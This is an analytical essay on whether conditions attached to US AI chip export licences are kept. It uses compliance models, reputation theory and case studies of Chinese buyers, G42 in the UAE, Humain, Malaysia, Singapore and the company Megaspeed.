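China's largest technology companies should be good candidates for this kind of enforcement. They expect to need computing for many years, and they are too well known to disappear and come back under another name. In May 2026, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each licence covered up to 75,000 chips, so together they would have allowed about 750,000, more than the highest estimate of a year's Chinese production. In return, buyers had to promise, among other things, to screen their customers and keep military users off the chips.

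But Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, and none of them had received a chip. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 H200s each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says that China approves imports case by case and that each company has to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, higher than the figure reported in May.

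James connects the limits with China's drive for independence in semiconductors. When Tencent orders H200s, Huawei loses that order, and Chinese chipmakers need orders to pay for new factories and better software. In August 2025, Beijing's regulators had already steered state-backed buyers away from the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and many of them cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing may also want to limit American leverage, because Washington can make a stronger threat to cut off chips when Chinese companies depend on them more.

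The import limits reduce b, the benefit of US supply. If a company can import only 10,000 of the 75,000 chips on its licence, and each chip is worth the same to it, the annual advantage in the example falls from $2.5 million to about $0.33 million. The company then complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.98.

Whether this happens depends on the type of breach. A company that wants to resell its chips also has fewer to sell, so its gain falls along with its loss and the threshold stays at 0.89. But a military customer might need only a few thousand chips to train a model. The company could earn as much from that customer as before, while the licence it risked would be worth much less.

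The limits should also raise *a* over time, because they give Huawei customers and experience. In the short run, they may have lowered it for some companies, which had to compete for a limited supply of domestic chips. The discount factor has to include the chance that future sales happen, which now requires two governments' approval. If each government has a 90 percent chance of allowing next year's purchase, and the two decide independently, a discount factor of 0.95 falls to 0.77. That is too low for the company to comply in the original example, even though the company is patient.

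In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips. Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Nvidia's sales to China were under heightened scrutiny at the time. A buyer that expects no further shipments has no future supply to lose by breaking its promises about the chips it already has. It might still keep them if it hopes that shipments will resume or that a better chip will be licensed. Congress is moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China, which would remove part of that hope.

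The delivery figures show that ByteDance and Tencent had much less future supply at stake than the size of their licences suggested. The figures don't show whether the companies have kept their conditions. The huge first purchase that IAPS worried about has not happened so far, because Beijing kept the purchases small.

New Matrix, one of the approved companies, fits the theory much less well than Tencent does. It had US approval to assemble H200s into computers, so press accounts that call it a "buyer" are not quite accurate. Those accounts go back to a New York Times investigation by Ana Swanson, Kalley Huang and Keith Bradsher (2026), published in Singapore as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*. The company's listed address in a Beijing industrial park was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't include the company, and the property managers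 had no record of it.

New Matrix was 17 months old when the reporters investigated. Its owners had ties to a private equity fund that the US government had put on a trade blacklist in 2024, and two analysts thought the company might be a front for firms linked to the fund. If the analysts are right, the people behind New Matrix already had reason to expect refusals under their own names, and losing this company would do them little harm. An empty office does not breach a licence, though, and the company may operate elsewhere.

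### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

A recipient that cares about the future is more likely to keep an agreement, but it may also take longer to accept one. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, two states first settle which of several possible agreements to adopt, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. They then face a repeated temptation to cheat. The more they value the future, the easier it is to deter cheating. But they will then have to live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones.

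For example, a recipient could accept terms worth $5 million a year today, or refuse and take its outside option of $2.5 million a year until it gets terms worth $6 million a year. It wouldn't wait even a year with a discount factor of 0.5, but it would wait up to six years with a discount factor of 0.95.

Fearon wrote about agreements between states. A single firm usually can't negotiate the conditions of its licence with BIS, but governments can bargain over the policy behind it. The H200 sales began under an arrangement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to end the deadlock over deliveries. About seven months passed between the January rule and the first reports of large deliveries. The delay is consistent with Fearon's argument, since China expects to need computing for decades and so had reason to hold out for better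 terms. But Beijing would also have delayed imports if it wanted to protect Huawei, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish the two motives.

### Gan's model of an AI agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a different agreement, in which two rival countries pause development of their most advanced AI. Each would gain from secretly continuing while the other waits. The countries pay for monitoring, which may discover a secret advance in time for the other country to respond. If it does, that country can restart its own programme, and both end up in the race they had tried to avoid.

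In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from a race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time and loses 1.5 if the other country responds. By the same rule as for the one-time trader, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent, to deter cheating. Gan adds that a country won't join if monitoring costs it more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race.

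The time available to respond shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power and a secret programme could catch up faster. This time starts at 12 months and falls to 5.7 after two years. Inspectors must therefore find cheating sooner, which costs more. In the example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive for the countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts.

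The limit on cost also applies to chip licences. Suppose monitoring costs the recipient $1 million a year in staff time and disruption, but doubles the chance of punishment to 40 percent. The annual advantage of US supply falls from $2.5 million to $1.5 million, but compliance is still easier to sustain, because the lowest discount factor it requires falls from 0.89 to 0.83. If monitoring cost more than $2.5 million a year, the recipient would do better to refuse the licence and rely on Huawei or smugglers. Better Chinese chips would therefore weaken the threat of a cut-off and reduce how much inspection buyers will accept.

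Gan also requires that a country prefer restarting its programme to waiting after it discovers a breach. In the main example it does, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But when Gan uses a much higher risk that a race ends in catastrophe, the leading country would at first rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. BIS faces a milder version of this problem whenever a cut-off would disrupt trade talks that the White House cares about more than the breach. More inspections wouldn't help if the recipient knew that BIS would keep approving its licences.

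Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates can't be used to estimate how long a chip licence will hold. The model also covers a single round of decisions without discounting, but the value of future supply comes entirely from later rounds. In Gan's agreement, both countries give up something they could do themselves, whereas a chip buyer accepts limits in exchange for a product and can often buy a worse one from another seller.

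## Reputation for keeping conditions

A recipient's reputation here means what others infer about its future conduct from its past conduct. If a company diverts American chips, others who had nothing to do with the licence may become less willing to deal with it. A bank that hears of the breach may charge it more for its next loan, and a foreign government may refuse to sell it other sensitive equipment.

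*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) distinguishes reputation from retaliation. The party that suffered the breach retaliates, as when BIS refuses a recipient's next licence, while the recipient loses reputation with anyone who now thinks it less reliable. Publicising breaches should improve compliance if recipients worry about their reputations, but will add little if they fear only BIS.

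A government may also respond to a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another, which Downs and Jones call a "linkage penalty". The United States, for example, sometimes threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. It did so to put pressure on China, not because it had concluded that China would cheat on tariffs. Downs and Jones suggest distinguishing these two motives by where the government stops cooperating. A government that doubts its partner's reliability pulls back where it would lose most from another breach, while one applying pressure pulls back where the partner would lose most.

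### Guzman's argument

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman defends the importance of reputation in *Reputation and International Law* (2006). In his model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to keep a promise if it loses no more than some amount, X, by doing so. They expect a state with a bad reputation to keep a promise only if it loses no more than a smaller amount, Y.

Suppose observers expect a state with a good reputation to give up as much as $10 million (X) to keep a promise, and a state with a bad reputation to give up as much as $4 million (Y). If a state keeps a promise that costs it $2 million, observers learn nothing, because they expected either kind of state to keep it. Guzman's example of compliance that reveals nothing is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Observers also learn nothing if a state breaks a promise that would have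 cost it $20 million to keep. But if the cost is $7 million, a state with a bad reputation can improve it by complying, and a state with a good reputation will damage it by cheating.

Guzman wrote about states and treaties, but the model extends easily to companies with chip licences. A university that never wanted to resell its server earns no credit for keeping it, while a data-centre operator that turns down a smuggler's $7 million offer does, as long as somebody finds out about the offer.

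For reputation to keep a recipient honest, four things have to be true:

1. Other people learn of the breach.
2. They blame a lasting trait of the recipient, such as impatience or indifference to the law.
3. They expect this trait to affect the recipient's other dealings.
4. The recipient loses more from those dealings than it gains from the breach.

Damage to a buyer's reputation can help deter violations by adding to its other losses. The repeat buyer in the earlier example, with a $5 million gain and a 20 percent chance of punishment, complies if it has $20 million at stake. If losing its chip supply would cost it only $15 million, damage to its reputation has to cost it another $5 million. A company that expects to earn $100 million from other partners would lose that $5 million if their suspicions reduced those earnings by 5 percent. This could happen even if BIS never brought a case,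 since a partner such as a bank doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court.

### Objections to each premise

Outsiders often won't learn of a breach. Downs and Jones acknowledge that information about compliance is extremely poor for many agreements, and that much of it comes from the states themselves. With chips, outsiders may not even know what the recipient promised. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements attached to its first large licences for the Gulf. Unless those requirements are public, a bank or a foreign government can't judge whether the recipients have met them.

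Those who do learn of a breach may not blame it on a lasting trait of the state or firm. Downs and Jones imagine a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but fails to build a website. A neighbour who has just met him might decide he is untrustworthy and not let him look after her house, but one who has known him since childhood would conclude only that he is bad at programming. States also break agreements because they have suddenly become harder to keep, for example when a recession makes tariffs popular. Observers who understand the cause may expect the state to comply again once the recession ends. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, adds that observers may blame the current leader and expect better of the next one.

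The sharpest disagreement is over whether a bad reputation carries over to other dealings. Downs and Jones argue that states have several reputations. When a state breaks an agreement, others should change their expectations only about agreements that face similar changes in cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke. In their example, the United States had fallen behind on its payments to the United Nations but had paid its NATO bills. NATO officials had no reason to worry about the UN's experience, and officials at each organisation based their policy on how the United States treated that organisation.

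Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations, but replies that each one still gives them a reason to comply. A state with a good name in trade will protect it, whatever it does about pollution. In his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, he compared the effects of a breach to ripples from a stone dropped in a lake, which weaken as they spread. Brewster objects that a breach in one area can make compliance elsewhere more likely. A newly elected Green government, for example, may break a trade agreement that limits environmental rules and keep its environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did.

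A breach of chip conditions should therefore be most useful for predicting how a government will handle other controlled technology, such as drones or chipmaking equipment, which often involves the same customs officers and sometimes the same Chinese buyers. It is a much weaker guide to whether the government will repay its debts. The value of the agreement also matters, because a government that carelessly lets a few servers leave the country might still guard a data centre that its economic plans depend on.

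The recipient may also lose less from the ended dealings than it gained by breaking the conditions. Brewster points out that excluding an offender can harm whoever excludes it. If members of a climate treaty shut out a country that missed its targets, they would probably get more pollution. Similarly, if American companies stop selling to a Gulf state, Huawei may gain the customer, and it has no obvious reason to distrust that customer for breaking American rules. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a later law article, argues that states that break international law risk more than exclusion from treaties, because other states can come to see them as security threats.

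Guzman answers most of these objections by saying that reputation is one influence among several and can tip a close decision. Brewster replies that this makes the theory hard to test. When the Bush administration broke trade law by raising steel tariffs in 2002, Guzman's approach could support the conclusion that the tariffs had badly damaged America's reputation or that they had hardly affected it. To test the theory on chips, researchers would have to specify in advance who is watching a recipient and what those observers would withhold after a breach.

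### Evidence from government debt

Government debt offers better evidence because it leaves a public record and creditors have few ways besides reputation to enforce repayment. For centuries the law made it difficult to sue foreign governments, and most borrowers owned little abroad that a creditor could seize.

In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) used archives in nine countries to study lending to governments over three centuries. Using statistics and case studies, he compared his reputational theory with the main alternatives, in which creditors threaten force, impose trade sanctions or jointly deny defaulters new loans. He found strong support for his theory and little evidence that creditors used any of these punishments.

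Tomz and Wright (2012) report in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* that, among 30 governments that had borrowed by 1872, those with good records paid around 5.5 percent interest, while new borrowers and past defaulters paid more than 8 percent. Recent defaulters paid more than 25 percent. Significant differences remained after Tomz accounted for the governments' debts and export earnings. In a separate group of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece managed to borrow while still in default, and it needed loan guarantees from England, France and Russia.

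The evidence on force is more disputed. Some historians argue that creditors commonly used gunboats to collect debts before 1913. Tomz replies that investors also lent to countries they could not coerce, and that borrowers repaid militarily strong creditors no more often than weak ones.

Lenders seem to charge defaulters higher rates to cover the risk rather than to punish them, as one would expect if reputation is a prediction about future conduct. If the higher rates were a punishment, holders of the risky debt should have earned unusually large profits, but two studies that Tomz and Wright cite, covering 1850 to 1983 and 1970 to 2000, found no such profits. Lenders also seem to consider why a country defaulted. In one study, half of the countries that had suffered a natural disaster could borrow normally again within three years, while half of all defaulters still couldn't after seven.

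A bad reputation fades, though. Defaults in the 1930s raised borrowing costs after 1970 by only about 0.2 percentage points, and Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela each found lenders often enough to default at least eight times. Most of the evidence is about how one default affects later borrowing. Tomz and Wright consider it plausible that default also damages a government's standing in areas such as trade or military alliances, but note that few researchers have tested this. The results support Guzman's view that reputation matters and are compatible with Downs and Jones's view that its effects are narrow.

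A chip supplier, like a lender, hands over something valuable and then depends on how the recipient behaves. But a diverted server may go unnoticed for months, while a missed interest payment is public. Lenders also compete with each other and can charge a doubtful borrower more, whereas chip buyers need one government's permission. BIS can offer a doubtful buyer fewer chips or stricter inspections, but it can't raise the price to cover the risk. A lender that misjudges a borrower loses its own money, while Nvidia has usually been paid by the time anyone diverts the chips. The US government may also want things from the recipient's government that are unrelated to chips.

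Borrowing countries and chip buyers have less reason to protect their reputations when they have alternatives. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, argue that a country gets only temporary benefits from a good reputation with bankers if it can save safely regardless of its past conduct. A data centre operator with a stockpile of chips or a good Chinese supplier likewise has less need of a good reputation with the US government.

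### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so the company and the state have unusually close ties.

Huawei once provided G42's technology infrastructure. Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The officials may have had more serious reasons than the public knew. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies gathered information in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given Huawei technology that improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye notes that the newspaper cited two sources. Even if the report is right, G42 would have broken an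 American licence only if the technology was subject to American controls.

In December 2023, G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later, Xiao told the newspaper that G42 had also sold its investments in China. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement. Fortune (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it pushed out Huawei.

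At this stage Washington was rewarding G42 for choosing the American side over the Chinese one. By Guzman's reasoning, that choice was weak evidence that G42 would keep a promise that went against its interests. American chips were better than Chinese ones, and Microsoft's money and support made the switch more attractive. A company that secretly planned to share its chips with China would have had the same reasons to drop Huawei in public.

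### The May 2025 agreement and the November licence

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in artificial intelligence. The UAE promised, among other things, to match its own data-centre projects with investment in American ones. Trump's administration had just announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required a licence for each sale of AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

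The chips took much longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before approving any sales, and that the State Department hinted at continuing concerns about sending sensitive technology there. Just Security suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may explain the concern. If so, G42's past did hurt it, because it had to wait for chips and received fewer than it wanted.

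On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The approval covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it is unclear from published accounts whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. Just Security describes the total as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The Middle East Institute's figure of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies that 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, so the limit was more likely 35,000 each. G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier talks.

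The delay suggests that investment was a condition for the licence. A less official explanation involves Sheikh Tahnoon, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial before the approval. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded the company. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee have raised concerns about this relationship and about G42's ties to companies linked with the Chinese military. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the licence, and Humain received the same approval.

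A record of compliance can't explain much at this point, because G42 had not yet received the chips that the conditions covered. BIS may have known how G42 had handled earlier American equipment, but it has not published that record.

### The easing of July 2026

The UAE then became a military partner in the American war with Iran. According to US officials cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict*, the UAE took part in strikes, intercepted Iranian missiles and drones, and helped protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

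On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes many of America's closest allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used World Liberty Financial's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

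Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for G42 and the Emirati government. This is roughly right about how many chips they can buy, but it overstates the legal change. BIS kept its restrictions on dangerous uses and on barred users, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS must approve each recipient by name. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also stresses that only approved entities can get the chips. Just Security's warning that the change removed limits on remote use by Chinese companies was stronger in July, before BIS issued its November rule on data centres that serve those companies, which applies worldwide.

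In its press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the decision by citing the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also mentioned the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and its renewed promise to invest in American data centres. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American companies.

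The full rule does mention compliance. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and says its export control officer there works closely with Emirati authorities. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). But BIS cites no inspection of G42's data centres and doesn't discuss how the company kept the conditions of its November licence. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the change, so there was little to inspect.

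The scope of the rule also makes alignment the more likely explanation. BIS eased controls on drones, satellites, military goods and oil industry equipment at the same time as those on chips. An official who had learned only that G42 looked after its servers well would have had no reason to relax the rules for drones. The easing looks more like a reward in one area for help in another, the reverse of a linkage penalty.

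A defender of the rule could answer that military support is evidence of reliability. The UAE depends on American protection from Iran, so it would risk a great deal by breaking the conditions on chips. This argument is reasonable and fits Downs and Jones's claim that states keep the agreements they value most. But the UAE may also think that Washington needs its help too much to punish a breach, in which case the alliance would make the conditions easier to break.

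### Humain as a comparison

Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, began work in 2025 and had almost no record for BIS to judge, while G42 had a long and suspect one. Yet the Commerce Department approved chip exports to both companies together and announced the same requirements for each. There is a precedent for this, since lenders in 1872 also treated new borrowers much like past defaulters.

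In July 2026, BIS eased the terms for the UAE but left the Saudi licence requirement in place. If compliance explained the difference, G42 should have complied better than Humain with the November licences, but there is no public evidence that it did. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and has continued to expand. In October 2026 it announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

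Investment promises don't easily explain the difference either, because Saudi Arabia had pledged $600 billion to the United States in May 2025. The UAE's part in the war fits the timing better, but the two countries also differ in other ways. G42 has reportedly promised to become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more control over it, and the UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since 2024. The Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon are another possible cause. Two countries are too few to separate these influences.

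| What Washington might be rewarding | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A record of compliance | Larger shipments after clean inspections, and refusals after breaches even by allies | BIS cited the UAE's trade controls, but no inspection of G42 |
| Investment | Approvals that follow payments and grow with them | Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE on its pledges before the November 2025 licence |
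| Alignment | Approvals after political or military support, covering many kinds of goods | The July 2026 easing followed the UAE's support in the war and covered military goods as well as chips |

Compliance may still have been necessary, because the easing would have been much harder to defend in Congress if investigators had found G42's first Blackwell chips in Shenzhen. A recipient in this position has reason to avoid a public scandal, but little reason to do more than its conditions require. It may gain more from a new investment in the United States than from a better system for tracking its servers.

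The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and if the companies haven't become American by then, they will have to apply to keep the approvals. BIS says it considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" when companies ask for access to other goods it controls. If it applies the same test to G42's chips and publishes what its inspectors found, other recipients will have better reason to believe that a clean record counts. They will have less reason to believe it if BIS renews the approvals without mentioning the record, or refuses to renew them after a diplomatic quarrel.

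## When a government's promise depends on private firms

The chairman of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the government that makes promises to Washington can largely control the company that holds the chips. In most other countries, the government and the company are separate. A minister can promise that no chips will go on to China, but a private company owns the servers and would keep the profit from selling them.

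The US government relies on the host state to police its firms, and the host state relies on those firms to follow the rules. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it can't fully observe. The firms know best where the chips are and who uses them.

Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, describe a similar problem in the arms trade. They write that companies supply the weapons, although people usually think of states as the suppliers. The supplier states all benefit from restricting sales, but each is tempted to let its own firms sell if the others won't find out. Whether they cooperate depends partly on how patient they are, how well they can monitor each other and whether their threats are credible. A state that receives AI chips and could allow their re-export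 faces much the same temptation.

Suppose policing its chip firms costs a government K a year, counting both staff and the business that moves elsewhere. If Washington restricts the country's chip supply, the country loses L. The government puts the chance of a restriction at u if it doesn't police and v if it does. Policing is worthwhile when

(u − v)L ≥ K

A government has less reason to police firms if it can't do so well. If a restriction would cost $500 million and policing cuts its probability from 30 to 15 percent, policing saves $75 million on average, which justifies spending $50 million on it. But if poorly trained inspectors cut the probability only to 25 percent, the same spending saves just $25 million.

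### Telling inability from unwillingness

A host state may fail to stop diversion because it can't police its firms, because it doesn't want to, or because its own law doesn't forbid what they are doing. Chayes and Chayes would first look for signs that the state is unable to stop it, while Downs and colleagues would suspect that it is unwilling. The government's conduct offers some clues about which explanation is right.

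| Reason for failure | Conduct one would expect | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state cannot police | It asks other governments for evidence, and prosecutes when it gets enough | Training, inspectors and shared sales records |
| The state will not police | It delays even when it has both the evidence and the legal power, or acts only under pressure | Threats or rewards |
| Its law does not forbid the act | Officials say the conduct is legal, or prosecutors charge a related offence such as fraud | A new law |

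These explanations can overlap, because a government that doesn't want to enforce the conditions can leave a gap in the law for years or give its customs service too few staff. The best evidence of its willingness is therefore what it does once the obstacle is gone, for example after parliament passes a law or Washington hands over serial numbers.

### Malaysia

In early 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Fortune reports that the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, then formed a task force with the digital minister to regulate data centres more tightly. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country.

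Malaysia still requires no permit to import the chips. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the trade ministry said Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose on their own, although it expects companies to take them into account. A company that ships chips to China without a Malaysian permit now breaks Malaysian law, but it may not be breaking that law if it violates only an American condition, such as a limit on who may use the chips.

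The gap in the law explains much of Malaysia's inaction before July 2025, but less of it afterwards. In October 2026 the authorities used their powers to intercept falsely declared servers worth $12.2 million, so they were able and willing to stop at least some shipments.

Malaysian officials were slower to question a large company. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities had been investigating since 2024. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, as there was no "credible evidence or a formal request ...". Three days later, his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again.

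Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on the same day that Malaysia had still received no formal request, so the government evidently didn't need one to begin checking. But it had come under much more pressure in the meantime, because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former head had drawn worldwide attention and Malaysia expected new American controls. On 19 November, the day those controls took effect, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other agencies would help review AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government seems more likely to have been reluctant to check than unable to, although officials may have started some checks before they announced them.

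Malaysia has a commercial reason to be reluctant. Teoh reports that approved data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 percent of all approved investment, to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 percent. These figures are for planned investment, not revenue, and approved projects don't always go ahead. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to disclose their end users, and the government might drive away some of that business if it began asking.

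But much of the business was legal under American rules until November 2026, so Malaysia had little duty to discourage it. The government also has reason to fear losing its supply of American chips. In November, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled pending a decision from Washington. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors wondered how much business it did with Megaspeed. One banker said of companies under American investigation that "no lender will touch you". Guzman's theory predicts this kind of wider reputational damage, which began before any court had found a breach.

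### Singapore

Singapore's companies can trade in chips that never pass through its port. Fortune reports that customers billed in Singapore account for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but that shipments to the country account for only 1 to 2 percent. Its customs officers can't inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Singaporean firm paid for it.

In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth around $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore asked both Malaysia and the United States for help finding out where they went next. The minister K. Shanmugam said, "We do not know for certain at this point" (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive in a case involving 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore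 step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers "smuggled" in its headline, but the article describes questionable purchases of machines that may contain Nvidia chips.

Local law may not forbid the diversion itself, which would explain why prosecutors charged fraud. Fraud consists of deceiving the seller, so they don't have to prove that the chips reached China. But the charge wouldn't work against a buyer whose supplier knew the truth.

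AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean laws, while the American investigation continued separately. The police had questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and released her because they found no basis for prosecution.

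Singapore also says it lacked evidence. Its authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies. American officials point out that they visited Megaspeed together with Singaporean police in June 2025. Both accounts could be true, since the Americans could have joined the visit without sharing much information.

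This evidence suggests that unwillingness to act is a weaker explanation for Singapore than for Malaysia. Singapore has brought charges in at least two cases. In one of them, it asked for information before Washington made the matter public. Washington could test both governments' willingness by giving them the serial numbers of the missing chips, because they could then no longer cite a lack of evidence as a reason for doing nothing.

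### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Alice Huang was little known in the industry when she committed Megaspeed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. In 2024 she attended a party with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

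Megaspeed rents out computing from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. One of its main customers is the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. C4ADS found that the company has a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. Having Chinese owners or customers would not prove that chips were diverted.

The main evidence for diversion is that Nvidia found fewer of its chips at Megaspeed than the company had imported. Bloomberg found from customs data that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's data-centre equipment, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. About 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, are unaccounted for.

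Some of the missing chips may have an innocent explanation. New servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months, and the two counts may cover different dates. Customs declarations can also contain errors. Epoch AI lists the 50,000 chips (about 111,000 H100-equivalents) as an alleged diversion, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Epoch AI assumed in April 2026 that Megaspeed was a different company from the one that allegedly diverted Super Micro's servers. But in December, prosecutors linked Shuwei Shao, a defendant in the Super Micro case, to Megaspeed's purchases. If some of the same servers appear in both sets of allegations, Epoch counted them twice.

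Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out the official timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check there and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.
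- On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and a Singaporean firm called Apex Enterprise Solutions. It will now review their licence applications under a presumption of denial.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. It did not find that any of them had diverted a chip. Alibaba, which reportedly owns Apex, says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its rights.

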